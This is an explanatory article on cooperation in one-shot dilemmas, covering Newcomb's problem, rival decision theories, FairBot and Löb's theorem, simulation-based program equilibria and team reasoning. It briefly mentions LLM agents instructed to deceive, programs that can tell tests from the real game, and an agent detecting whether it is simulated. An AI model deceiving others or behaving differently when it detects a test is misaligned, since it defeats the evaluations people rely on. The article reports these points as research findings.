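Hofstadter's friend Bob Wolf, a mathematician who defended defection, invented a game in which similarity can do harm. Twenty people sit in separate cubicles, each with a button. Anyone who presses it gets $100. If nobody presses, everyone gets $1,000, but if even one person does, those who held back get nothing. Unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, holding back is the best move if everyone else will do the same. It is worthwhile only if there is at least a one-in-ten chance that all nineteen others will hold back. If they decide independently, each must be about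 89 per cent likely to do so. Hofstadter said he would hold back, and Wolf said he would press. But Hofstadter saw that a player who wavers slightly has reason to think the others are wavering too, which makes her waver more. He called this "reverberant doubt", and thought smarter players would fall into it faster.

### Newcomb's problem

Philosophers were already arguing about a puzzle with the same structure. Robert Nozick published the first discussion of it in 1969 and credited the puzzle to the physicist William Newcomb. A chooser faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box containing $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take only the opaque box or both boxes. A reliable predictor has already studied her and has put the million in the opaque box only if he expected her to take that box alone.

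Evidential decision theory favours taking one box, because people who do so usually leave with a million dollars, while people who take both usually leave with a thousand. Causal decision theory, as philosophers usually understand it, favours taking both, because the predictor has already put the million in the box or left it empty, and either way a person who takes both gets $1,000 more.

In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis argued that the two puzzles are the same. In his version, each prisoner can take or leave a visible $1,000, and leaving it gives the other prisoner $1,000,000. Each gets $1,000,000 if both leave the money and $1,000 if both take it. If only one takes it, that prisoner gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma in which taking the money is defection.

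Each prisoner can describe her position in three statements. She may take or leave a thousand dollars. She may also get a million, but nothing she does now will affect whether she gets it. She will get the million only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand. The first two statements are also true in Newcomb's problem, but there the chooser will get the million only if the predictor foresees that she will leave her thousand.

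Lewis argued that the prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction need not come before the choice, as long as the chooser cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as some process produces a result that could serve as one. The ideal process would be to put a replica of the chooser in a replica of her predicament and see what the replica does. An imperfect replica would still have some predictive value, and the easiest one to find is another person in the same position. In the prisoner's dilemma, that person is the other prisoner, so each prisoner serves as the other's predictor.

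The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the prisoner's dilemma cites arguments by Hurley and by José Luis Bermúdez that the dilemma differs significantly from Newcomb's problem. Bermúdez argues that players in a strategic game by definition know nothing of each other's choices, which conflicts with the link between choice and prediction. The statistician Radford Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, considers this a dispute about words, because it doesn't settle what two prisoners should do if they believe their choices are linked. His own reservation is that Newcomb's predictor examines a particular person, whereas one embezzler's choice predicts another's no better than it predicts the choice of any other embezzler of the same type.

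### How alike must the players be?

Evidential decision theory makes it possible to calculate how much similarity cooperation requires. From here on, let *q* be the probability that the other player's move matches one's own, whichever move that is. (In the first section it was the probability that the other player cooperates.) With the payoffs in the first table, a cooperator gets 3 if the moves match and 0 if they don't, so she expects 3*q*. A defector gets 1 if they match and 5 if they don't:

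*q* + 5(1 − *q*) = 5 − 4*q*.

Cooperating is better when 3*q* > 5 − 4*q*, which means *q* > 5/7, or about 71 per cent.

The same reasoning works for any symmetric dilemma. Call the payoffs T for a lone defector, R for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection and S for a lone cooperator. If the moves match, a cooperator is better off than a defector by R − P. If they don't, a defector is better off by T − S. Cooperation therefore wins when *q*(R − P) > (1 − *q*)(T − S), which gives

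*q* > (T − S)/(T − S + R − P).

The psychologist Ilan Fischer proposed the same threshold in a theory meant to predict how people choose, not to say what is rational. In his version, *q* is how similar a player believes her opponent to be, and she cooperates when *q* exceeds the threshold.

The threshold varies a lot with the stakes. In *The Prisoner's Dilemma Paradox*, Collins (2022) derived it for a game in which a lone cooperator gets ten years in prison, two defectors get five years each, two cooperators get one year each, and a lone defector gets none.

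| Version of the game | T − S | R − P | Match needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First table | 5 | 2 | 71.4% |
| Collins (years in prison) | 10 | 4 | 71.4% |
| Howard (payoffs 3, 2, 1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 75% |
| Lewis (dollars) | 1,001,000 | 999,000 | 50.05% |

With Lewis's stakes, the other player need predict one's choice only slightly better than a coin toss would.

The chance that the other player makes the same choice may differ between a cooperator and a defector. Suppose a player thinks the other will cooperate with probability 0.5 if she cooperates and 0.1 if she defects. Her expected payoff is 1.5 from cooperating and 1.4 from defecting, so evidential decision theory recommends cooperation, even though she would then have a 50% chance of being exploited.

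Neal suggests that a player can estimate *q* by treating her own decision as a single observation of how people of her type behave. Suppose she initially thinks every fraction of cooperators among them equally likely. If she cooperates, the chance that the next person does too becomes 2/3, and if she defects it becomes 1/3. So *q* is 2/3, just short of 5/7. With the payoffs in the first table, she expects 2 from cooperating and about 2.33 from defecting, so even under evidential decision theory she should defect. With a million dollars at stake against a thousand, she should cooperate under the same theory, even if she had already seen several hundred such people and half of them had defected.

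### Setting the output of a procedure

Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, leads to cooperation by a different route. Under this theory, an agent chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run. A player who faces an exact copy of herself is running the same procedure as the copy, so either both cooperate and she gets 3, or both defect and she gets 1. She therefore cooperates. On this view, the dominance argument fails because it varies her move while holding the copy's fixed, and a single output can't produce two different moves.

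Hofstadter comes closest to this in his columns when he remarks that the recipients of his letter did not really have a choice, but had to reason. *Hofstadter's Superrationality*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this remark as the core insight of timeless decision theory, a forerunner of functional decision theory.

Functional and evidential decision theory lead to different choices when an action is correlated with something for a reason other than a shared procedure. In a standard example, a lesion causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. A simple application of evidential decision theory counts against smoking, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Under functional decision theory this evidence is irrelevant, because no output of the smoker's decision procedure would change whether the lesion is there.

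Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, asks the agent to choose a complete policy, with a move for everything she might observe, and to judge it as if she had not yet observed anything. It differs from evidential decision theory when a coin decides which of two copies moves first and the second sees the first one's move. Under evidential decision theory, a second mover who sees cooperation has nothing left to infer about the other copy, so she defects and takes 5 instead of 3. A first mover who foresees this defects, and both end up with 1. Judged before the toss, a policy of cooperating when first and answering cooperation with cooperation is worth 3, while a policy of cooperating when first and answering cooperation with defection is worth 2.5 on average. The updateless agent chooses the first policy and keeps to it even after seeing the other copy cooperate.

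The functional and updateless routes are clearest for exact copies, which give the same output because they run the same procedure on the same input, and harder to apply to near-copies. Suppose two players' procedures share their first nine steps and differ in the tenth. If a change in a shared step had made the first player's output different, the second player's output would probably have been different too, but not if the change had been in the tenth step. The two procedures don't determine which change to imagine when we ask what would have happened if the first player's output had been different.

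A deeper difficulty is that a deterministic procedure with a given input has only one possible output, so supposing a different output is a contradiction. In ordinary logic anything follows from a contradiction, so we cannot use it to work out what else would have been different. Theorists have not agreed on a definition of the "logical connection" that would fill this gap. A player could instead estimate how probable the other's move is given her own, but that again requires calculating *q*. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes this evidential approach in its theory of learning agents, which treat their own deliberations as evidence of what similar agents will do.

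### The charge of magical thinking

Hofstadter argued that a player can think "If I cooperate, everyone will" without believing that her choice influences the others. He used the example of a pile of sealed envelopes containing other people's answers to 507 divided by 13. Someone about to write 49 checks the division and corrects her answer to 39. She now expects to find 39 in the other envelopes, but she doesn't think her correction changed the answers inside them.

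This shows that he doesn't believe in telepathy, but the main objection doesn't depend on his believing in it. Lewis accepted that two prisoners might be certain to decide alike, and still thought that each should defect, because the dominance argument holds however alike they are. Howard mentions the philosopher A. J. Ayer's example of a Calvinist who abstains from sin in order to have been saved. Abstaining may be good evidence of salvation, but it doesn't cause it. Causal theorists think that a twin who cooperates confuses evidence with cause in the same way.

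Ken Binmore calls the symmetry argument the fallacy of the twins. He can agree that rational players will make the same choice in a symmetric game, but that conclusion depends on first working out which choice is rational, so the analysis can't start by excluding outcomes in which their choices differ. If the dominance argument is right, rational players all defect, and their choices still match. The philosopher Christoph Schmidt-Petri similarly observes that players who maximise their payoffs behave alike because the game is symmetric, so matching choices are no surprise. Collins adds that a decision to stay silent is unstable, because a prisoner who concludes that both will stay silent should notice that she would serve a year less if she confessed.

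Hofstadter replies that the other player would notice the same thing. He imagines two friends with identical tastes in music and two concerts on the same night. One friend wants to go to the first concert and have the other go to the second and report back. The report would be valuable only because their tastes are the same, but that also means the other friend will insist on the first concert. Likewise, a player who hopes to exploit a twin is counting on the twin to reason differently.

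This answers someone who hopes to get 5, but not someone who expects her twin to defect and defects herself, because Hofstadter says that a match is certain for either move. His first four premises therefore leave two consistent outcomes, and the fifth picks the one that everybody prefers. The arithmetic example has no such step, since the schoolgirl doesn't decide between 39 and 49 by asking which she would rather they both wrote. A defender can reply that preferences are inputs to a practical problem, as 507 and 13 are to an arithmetic problem. That is fair, but the argument then depends on a further principle, that a player should choose the best of the answers that everyone could share. Lewis and Binmore reject that principle, and the universality of reason doesn't establish it.

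Evidential theorists don't need the principle, because they need only show that a player's act is evidence of what the other player does. Critics sometimes argue that it isn't, because the smoker in the lesion example already feels the craving before she acts, so she learns nothing more about the lesion by lighting a cigarette. Perhaps a prisoner who already feels inclined to defect likewise learns nothing about the other prisoner by defecting. The philosopher Arif Ahmed, whom Neal quotes, answers that this argument fails if the players share a way of deliberating. A player can learn what she will decide only by finishing her deliberation, and until then either decision would be evidence of what her partner decides.

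Defenders also point out that twins who cooperate end up better off than twins who follow causal decision theory. The philosopher James Joyce considered this kind of complaint in a 1999 book on causal decision theory. He imagined a woman who takes both of Newcomb's boxes and is told by a millionaire that she should have taken one. She replies that there was never a million in her box, and that she took the most she could get. A twin who follows causal decision theory can similarly reply that her opponent was going to defect, so she could only get 1 by defecting or 0 by cooperating.

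Neal extends this reply to strangers who resemble each other. If would-be embezzlers come from one population and meet at random, those who cooperate do worse on average than those who defect. Cooperators can do better on average if there are several groups that cooperate at different rates and people meet only members of their own group. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, one with 90 per cent cooperators and the other with 10 per cent. With the payoffs in the first table, cooperators average 2.46 and defectors 1.72. Yet defectors do better within each group, getting 4.6 against cooperators' 2.7 in the first and 1.4 against 0.3 in the second. Cooperators do better overall because most of them belong to the more cooperative group, and nobody can join that group by cooperating.

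The argument is convincing for strangers but much less so for exact copies, because no copy ever defects against a cooperating copy and gets the defector's 4.6. Neal makes an exception for a predictor who simulates the chooser's thoughts, because the chooser then cannot tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the simulation, her choice determines what goes into the box, so even causal decision theory favours taking one box. That reason does not apply to two copies who play each other, because neither copy's move causes the other's.

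Neal also describes an election in which a conscientious voter supports the liberal candidate, though most conscientious people support the conservative. She thinks her decision whether to vote indicates what other conscientious people will do. Her voting would therefore be evidence that the conservative will do better, so under evidential decision theory she should stay at home. If that seems absurd, the same reasoning may appeal to people in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because they morally approve of cooperation.

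Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, proposes judging decision theories by imagining each one enforced across a population, for instance through education, and comparing the results. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the result of such a test would depend on who is covered. Requiring cooperation raises a player's payoff from 1 to 3 if the rule covers both players, but lowers it from 1 to 0 if it covers only her and her opponent defects. The causal theorist considers changing one player's choice, while the functional theorist considers changing both at once, so they are likely to disagree about which test is fair.

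The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry reports that formal work has clarified the assumptions on both sides but has not ended the dispute. Language models can produce either argument. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) gives two written justifications in response to the same 60 per cent similarity, one for cooperating and one for defecting.

### Selfish players who choose alike

Defenders of superrationality say matching choices are enough for cooperation, and the players need not share goals or care about each other. Hofstadter told his friends to maximise their own money, and the winner of the imaginary billion had to agree in writing not to share it. The players need not be especially rational either. Lewis pointed out that two people may also choose alike because they are prone to the same sorts of irrationality. The original argument requires a symmetric game, so applying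 it to unequal players, or to reasoners scattered across a large universe, takes further assumptions.

A superrational player differs from an altruist most clearly when her opponent decides by tossing a coin. An altruist who values the sum of the two payoffs still cooperates. The superrational player defects because her choice is no longer evidence of what her opponent will choose, and defecting gives her an expected 3 points, compared with 1.5 for cooperating.

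## Reading each other's decision procedure

Someone who rejects superrationality can still expect cooperation in a one-shot game if each player can inspect how the other will decide. A player can then adopt a conditional procedure, such as cooperating only with those whose own procedure leads them to cooperate with her. On this view, the players need neither a shared self nor a disputed theory of choice. Even a causal decision theorist has a reason to adopt such a procedure, because the other player will read it and respond to it. *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) draws the same contrast. Superrational players rely on a non-causal link between their choices, so their cooperation depends on taking one box in Newcomb's problem, whereas players who inspect each other cooperate because the other may observe what they do.

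### The program game

In a program game, two players meet only once, and each submits a computer program instead of choosing a move. Each program receives the other's source code (the text of the program) and then outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players get the usual payoffs for those two moves. In 2004 the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz defined a program equilibrium as a pair of programs where neither player could do better by switching to a different program while the other's stayed the same. This is Nash's definition of equilibrium, applied to the choice of a program.

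The dominance argument assumes that a player who switches to defection leaves the other's move unchanged. Causal theorists accept that this is true in the original dilemma but can fail in a program game, where submitting a different program gives the other program a different text to read and so may change its move. Two programs that always defect are still an equilibrium, because neither responds to what it reads.

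The players might be companies whose software agents trade with each other. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, also apply the idea to human institutions that can read each other's bylaws.

### Cooperating only with an exact copy

The simplest cooperative program compares the two source codes, cooperates if they are identical, and defects otherwise. Preston McAfee described it in 1984, and Howard and Tennenholtz described it later. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues call it CliqueBot in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014). If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 3. If one player submits anything else, the other's CliqueBot defects and the first player gets at most 1, so the pair is a program equilibrium.

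CliqueBot cooperates only with programs whose source code is identical to its own, which makes it fragile. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change how the program runs. The same happens if one player writes the program in Python and the other in C++. Barasz and colleagues compare a population of such programs to a war between incompatible cliques. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but she would first have to work out for herself which ones belong on it.

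### FairBot and Löb's theorem

Barasz and colleagues instead propose FairBot, a program that cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, and defects otherwise. The proofs use Peano Arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers that is strong enough to describe what programs do. As long as those axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

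When FairBot meets another FairBot, each will cooperate only after proving that the other will. Both programs do cooperate, as Vladimir Slepnev first proved using a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. The result is surprising because it seems that both would fail to find a proof and then defect. Critch reports putting a version of this puzzle to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, all of whom got it wrong at first.

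By Löb's theorem, if a system such as Peano Arithmetic can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S itself. This is surprising because it seems that a trustworthy system should be able to prove the first claim about any statement S, including statements it can't prove.

The proof of the theorem uses a self-referring sentence, L, which is equivalent to "if L is provable, then S". Suppose L is provable. Then "if L is provable, then S" is provable too. The system can also confirm that L is provable, because checking a proof is mechanical, so it can prove S. We assumed that S is true if it is provable, so S is true. We have shown that if L is provable, then S is true. L is equivalent to that statement, so we have proved L. Therefore L is provable, and S is true. The system can carry out this argument itself, so it proves S.

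For two FairBots, let A be the statement that the first cooperates with the second, and B the statement that the second cooperates with the first.

1. If A is provable, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true.
2. If B is provable, the first FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so A is true.
3. If the combined statement "A and B" is provable, then A and B are each provable.
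4. So if "A and B" is provable, it is true. Peano Arithmetic can prove this, because the first three steps use only the programs' definitions and simple logic.
5. By Löb's theorem, Peano Arithmetic therefore proves "A and B". Each FairBot finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and both cooperate.

Neither program has to go first, but the result depends on what the programs try to prove, not just on their being alike. Critch and colleagues describe a mirror image of FairBot that cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. It looks more trusting than FairBot, but the same argument, with "defect" in place of "cooperate", shows that two copies of it will both defect, which leaves each worse off than if both had cooperated.

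FairBot can cooperate with a version of itself in another programming language, and often with one that uses different axioms. More generally, Barasz and colleagues proved that if a program's move depends only on what it can prove about how an opponent acts toward it and toward certain simpler programs, it makes the same move against any two opponents that provably behave alike. CliqueBot can move differently against two such opponents. FairBot is more robust because it checks how the other program will behave, and that program doesn't have to resemble FairBot to pass.

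### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that always cooperates, and so gets 3 when it could have got 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a mistake. They imagine someone with a cold who would rather not infect other people. The virus could have mutated and put her in hospital, where it might have started an outbreak, but it didn't. She is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that "cooperates", yet nobody thinks she should repay it by infecting her friends. They admit the example is facetious, but argue that many things could count as CooperateBots if we describe them loosely enough.

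Their improved program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove both that its opponent will cooperate with it and that its opponent would defect against DefectBot, a program that always defects. The second test picks out opponents whose cooperation depends on how others treat them. CooperateBot fails this test, so PrudentBot exploits it. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot, which passes, and with its own copies, and no opponent can exploit PrudentBot.

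The second test needs a stronger set of axioms. FairBot defects against DefectBot because it finds no proof that DefectBot will cooperate, so PrudentBot has to prove that no such proof exists. An inconsistent system can prove anything, so proving that Peano Arithmetic cannot prove some statement also proves that Peano Arithmetic is consistent. Kurt Gödel showed that Peano Arithmetic, if consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. PrudentBot therefore adds an axiom for this test, stating that Peano Arithmetic is consistent.

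No program does best against every opponent, because for any program, someone could write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others.

### Proofs of limited length

No real computer can search through infinitely many proofs, so a practical FairBot has to stop at some maximum length. The limit can change the outcome. Critch and colleagues consider a game between DefectBot and the mirror program, which cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. If the program checks only proofs of up to 10 characters, the proof that DefectBot defects is too long for it to find, so it cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, it finds the proof and defects.

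Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, which implies that two FairBots with limited proof searches cooperate once the limit is high enough. The simplest version of the search is impractical to run because it checks every possible string of characters in alphabetical order, and an alphabet of 100 characters gives 10²⁰ strings of length ten alone. Practical proof-finding software uses shortcuts, but researchers normally work out what programs like FairBot would do by mathematical argument rather than by running them.

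*Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough work of this kind. It proves its results in about 159,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, and AI agents wrote most of the code. One result answers a question that Critch and colleagues had left open, about what happens when a limited FairBot plays its mirror image, the program made by swapping "cooperate" and "defect" everywhere in FairBot's code. The same swap turns any proof about how the two programs play each other into an equally long proof with their roles and moves reversed, so the programs must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects, so it defects and the mirror program cooperates.

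PrudentBot is harder to adapt. To cooperate with a limited FairBot, it must prove that FairBot's search for a proof fails against DefectBot, and that proof may exceed PrudentBot's own limit. Duclaux and colleagues traced the difficulty to an open question about how long a proof must be to show that no proof up to a given length ends in a contradiction. Two limited PrudentBots cooperate if the necessary proofs fit within the limit, and defect otherwise.

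### Simulation in place of proof

Proving anything useful about a large neural network may be impossible, but another program can still run it and see what it does. The obvious strategy is to simulate the opponent and copy its move. If both programs do this, the first simulates the second simulating the first, and so on without end.

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld proposed a solution, which *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) extends. With a small probability ε, his program cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates its opponent and copies the simulated move. When two such programs meet, the chain of simulations eventually ends, after an average of 100 runs if ε is 1 per cent. The last program in the chain cooperates and each program before it copies that move, so both players cooperate.

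With the payoffs in the first table, this pair is an equilibrium as long as ε is no more than 1/3. Suppose one player submits a program that defects with a small probability *d*. She gains 2 points each time she defects against a cooperator, or about 2*d* on average. But her program also defects with probability *d* when her opponent simulates it, and the opponent copies the result unless it skips the simulation. She therefore loses about 3*d*(1 − ε), which is at least as much as she gains when 1 − ε is 2/3 or more. Tit-for-tat likewise requires the chance of another round to be at least 2/3, and Kovarik and colleagues describe the simulating program as an instantaneous version of tit-for-tat.

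With three players, each simulation would start nearly two more on average, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, which determines how deep the simulations go. The programs can then sustain as wide a range of outcomes as repeated games can. Without the shared numbers, the programs can't sustain some of these outcomes. In one example, three pirates get 10 gold pieces each if all cooperate, while a lone defector gets 14. The others can hold a defector to 9, but only if both of them hire a lawyer. If one pirate defects at random, the other two may see different results in their separate simulations, so sometimes only one hires a lawyer. A pirate who defects three-quarters of the time can therefore average more than 10.

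Kovarik and colleagues consider a device that simulates both agents together and shows them the result before they move. A single simulation doesn't help, because agents who have just watched one know they are now in the real game, and defect. So the simulated agents also watch a simulation, and so on, with a small chance at each level (say 1 per cent) that the device doesn't start another. The agents in the deepest simulation move first, and those one level up see what they did.

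An agent then can't tell whether it is real or in a simulation that others are watching. If it is real, it gains by defecting. If it is in a simulation, the real opponent may see the defection and retaliate. Kovarik and colleagues proved that this is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game, with the chance of another simulation in place of the chance of another round. By the earlier calculation for permanent retaliation, a chance of one half is enough to sustain cooperation with the payoffs in the first table.

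The main objection is that a capable agent might find a test that reveals whether it is simulated. The argument also assumes that simulated agents care only about payoffs in the real game. The two opponents can therefore remain strangers, but each simulated agent must act for its real counterpart's benefit.

### Seeing only how similar the other player is

Agents rarely have full access to each other's code, and it is hard to train a neural network to read another network as large as itself. In *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) therefore studied players who see only one number, a noisy measure of how much their policies differ. A policy is a rule that gives a move for each number the player might see.

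In the main example, a player who cooperates gives the other 3 points, and a player who defects gives herself 1. Each player chooses a threshold, then sees the gap between the two thresholds plus a random error between 0 and 1, drawn separately for each player. She cooperates if the number she sees is no higher than her own threshold. If both choose a threshold of 1, the gap is zero, so both always cooperate.

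Suppose one player lowers her threshold to 0.9. The gap is 0.1, so she defects whenever her error is above 0.8, or 20 per cent of the time. The other player defects whenever his error is above 0.9, or 10 per cent of the time. On average, she gains 0.2 points from her own defections and loses 0.3 from his, so the change leaves her worse off. This result depends on the payoffs. With the payoffs in the first table, where a lone defector gets 5, the same change would raise her average from 3 to 3.08, so full cooperation would not be an equilibrium.

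To test whether neural networks could learn to cooperate in this way, the researchers built a more complex one-shot dilemma. Each network's move was a mathematical function, and the payoffs depended on how close each function was to one representing cooperation and another representing defection. Each network received −1 if both fully cooperated and −5 if both fully defected. The networks took turns training, each to maximize its payoff against the other's current policy.

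In 26 runs from random starting points, the networks generally ended up defecting, with an average payoff of about −5.26. This is unsurprising, because a network gains nothing by responding to similarity unless its opponent already does. In another 28 runs, each network first trained separately to do well against copies of itself and against random opponents. All of them learned to cooperate when the difference was small and to move towards defection as it grew. After training against each other, 26 of the 28 pairs still partly cooperated. The average payoff across the 28 runs was about −2.77, slightly closer to full cooperation than to full defection, and the two networks in a pair usually earned almost the same.

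The networks lost some of their cooperation as they trained against each other. The experiment shows that self-interested training can preserve much of an existing cooperative tendency, but a separate first stage had to create that tendency. The method is closer to CliqueBot than FairBot is, since the networks still cooperate based on likeness. But likeness here is a matter of degree, and the measure compares how the networks would act in the same situations, so two networks with quite different internal workings could count as similar.

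### Hidden changes and unequal bargains

All these methods assume that what a player sees is true of the program that will actually play. Suppose instead that each player can always swap in a program that makes a different move but looks the same to her opponent. Duclaux and colleagues showed that the only equilibrium outcomes in which neither player randomises are then those of the original game, because each player can defect without changing her opponent's move. Testing a program on examples doesn't prevent this if the program can tell the tests from the real game. These methods also require that players can't change their programs after the exchange. Each player makes this commitment alone, unlike partners who bind themselves together irreversibly.

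Barasz and colleagues were cautious for similar reasons. They asked whether their results meant that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents would cooperate in one-shot dilemmas, and answered "no, not yet", mainly because a perfectly reliable exchange of source code is so artificial.

Partial information can be enough, though. Duclaux and colleagues took eight programs, including a limited FairBot, and gave each a signal about which program it faced, varying how much the signal revealed. A program cooperated only if it was confident enough that its opponent was one it would cooperate with under full information. When programs required 80 per cent confidence and the signal removed 47 per cent of their uncertainty, every equilibrium was mutual defection. At 48 per cent, full cooperation became an equilibrium, and every simulated population in which successful programs spread ended up fully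 cooperating. Programs that required certainty needed full information. The sharp threshold may not hold generally, because the result is based on eight chosen programs and assumes one answer to the open question about proof lengths. Under the other answer, cooperation still appears when programs learn enough, but not at a single threshold.

Mutual inspection also leaves the players with as many equilibria as repeated play does, so even if they can read each other's code perfectly, they still have to settle which bargain to strike. Tennenholtz proved a counterpart of the folk theorem, showing that programs can sustain in equilibrium any payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their moves independently, provided that each gets at least as much as the others could hold her to. The earlier lopsided split of 4 points and 1.5 on average is therefore possible here too. One player submits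 a program that cooperates half the time if the other's program always cooperates, and otherwise always defects. The other player then does best to submit a program that always cooperates, because any other would get him at most 1.

Similarity helps with this problem. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that in symmetric games like their example, with a reasonable measure of difference, an equilibrium must give both players equal payoffs if no other equilibrium is better for both. Otherwise, the player getting less could submit a copy of the other's policy.

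### Language models as readers of code

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes replacing proof with a language model's judgement. The model acts as an approximate interpreter of the opponent's code, so that an agent can respond to what the code appears to do.

Such a reader doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a player cooperates whenever she predicts that the other's program will cooperate, and her prediction is right with probability *q*. With the payoffs in the first table, if *q* is above 5/7, the other player should submit a program that cooperates. Evidential decision theory gave the same threshold for players who reason alike. Here causal decision theory gives it too, because his choice of program affects her prediction.

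Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, measured how well language models make such predictions. They gave the models 239 programs for the repeated dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time with the strategy names hidden, and 84 per cent with every name in the code scrambled. This task is easier than FairBot's because the opponent ignores the program it faces, so the prediction isn't circular.

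The researchers also had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs that could read each other's code. Each pair's programs played ten rounds of the dilemma, then the agents saw each other's program and the results and wrote new programs, ten times in all. The first programs made the most use of the opponent's code. Later ones relied much more on past moves, often with simple strategies similar to tit-for-tat. Because the game was repeated, programs could cooperate by responding to past moves, which is simpler than reading code, and most came to do so. In a simulation of which agents would spread, a population instructed to cooperate without deception was stable, and so was one instructed to deceive where useful.

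## Team reasoning: asking what we should do

In the game Hi-Lo, two players each choose "high" or "low" without communicating. If both choose high, each gets 2. If both choose low, each gets 1. If their choices differ, neither gets anything. Hi-Lo has none of the conflict that makes the Prisoner's Dilemma hard, because both players get the same payoff in every outcome. Neither can gain by exploiting the other, and both can see which outcome is best. Gold and Sugden (2007) report in *Collective Intentions and Team Agency* that 54 of 56 students chose high in one experiment.

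Yet players cannot conclude from standard game theory that they should choose high. A rational player should choose it if she thinks the chance that the other player will is above one third, and otherwise she should choose low. But he is rational too, so he should choose high only if he expects her to, which depends on what he thinks she expects of him, and so on without end. Both choosing high and both choosing low are equilibria. Karpus and Gold (2016), in *Team Reasoning*, point out a third, in which each player chooses high only a third of the time. That gives each an average payoff of 2/3, which is worse than if both always chose low.

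In *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, Gold and Colman (2018) explain why several obvious answers fail. John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten added a rule that rational players choose the equilibrium that is best for everyone, if there is one. They considered it a stopgap, because it assumes what it should explain, and Harsanyi later dropped it. It also doesn't help that high stands out, because a player has reason to choose the option that stands out only if she expects the other player to choose it too.

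A third answer is that a player with no idea what the other will do should treat the other's two moves as equally likely. High is then worth 1 to her on average and low is worth 1/2, so she chooses high. But the other player can reason the same way, and if the reasoning is sound he will choose high for certain, so his moves were not equally likely.

Evidential decision theory does favour high. If the players' moves will match with probability *q* whichever move a player makes, her expected payoff is 2*q* from high and *q* from low. But Gold and Colman object to this argument for the same reason causal theorists do. Anyone who thinks the psychological twins should both defect needs some other reason to choose high.

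### Changing who decides

The economists Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden found that reason by replacing the question "What should I do?", which has no definite answer in Hi-Lo, with "What should we do?", which does. A player who uses team reasoning compares all four combinations of moves, not just her own two moves. She finds the combination that is best for the pair and then does her part in it. Bacharach's fullest account is *Beyond individual choice* (Bacharach and Gold, 2006), an unfinished book that Gold and Sugden edited after his death.

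Gold and Sugden set out the reasoning as an argument that each member of a group can go through alone:

1. I am a member of this group.
2. Every member identifies with the group, and so thinks of it as the agent.
3. Every member wants the group to do as well as possible by the same measure.
4. One combination of moves does better by that measure than any other.
5. Therefore I should do my part in that combination.

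The second, third and fourth premises must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on. None of them is a prediction of the other player's move, so the player avoids the circularity that stopped her when she reasoned as an individual. She can work out his move from the premises, but she doesn't need to do so before choosing her own.

If the group has only one member, the argument becomes ordinary individual reasoning. Gold and Sugden therefore see team reasoning as a more general version of the standard theory, with the same idea of rationality. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player can reason validly to "I should defect" or to "we should both cooperate", but she can't combine the two arguments, because they rest on different assumptions about whether the agent is the player or the pair.

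Some philosophers doubt the last step, from what we should do to what I should do. Bacharach thought this step followed logically. He argued that if I believe we should pass each other on the left, I must also believe that I should pass you on the left. That seems wrong if I know you are about to pass on the right, because doing my part would then cause a collision. The requirement of common knowledge excludes such cases, so it matters a great deal what happens when a player is unsure about the other.

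Team reasoning can also give players different parts. Searle described two cooks making a hollandaise sauce together, one stirring while the other pours. The superrational argument depends on players in the same position reaching the same choice, whereas team reasoners need to agree only on which combination of actions is best.

Even when two players' moves match, an observer may not be able to tell whether they reasoned as a team. Gold and Sugden imagine two pairs who all choose high in Hi-Lo. In one pair, each player thinks the other is equally likely to make either move, and chooses high for her own benefit. In the other, each takes the standpoint of "we", thinking of the pair as the agent and doing her part. The philosopher Olle Blomberg argues that people who act as if they were parts of a single agent are not necessarily cooperating. To cooperate, he argues, they must also act as if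 to achieve the goal that a single, properly functioning body would have.

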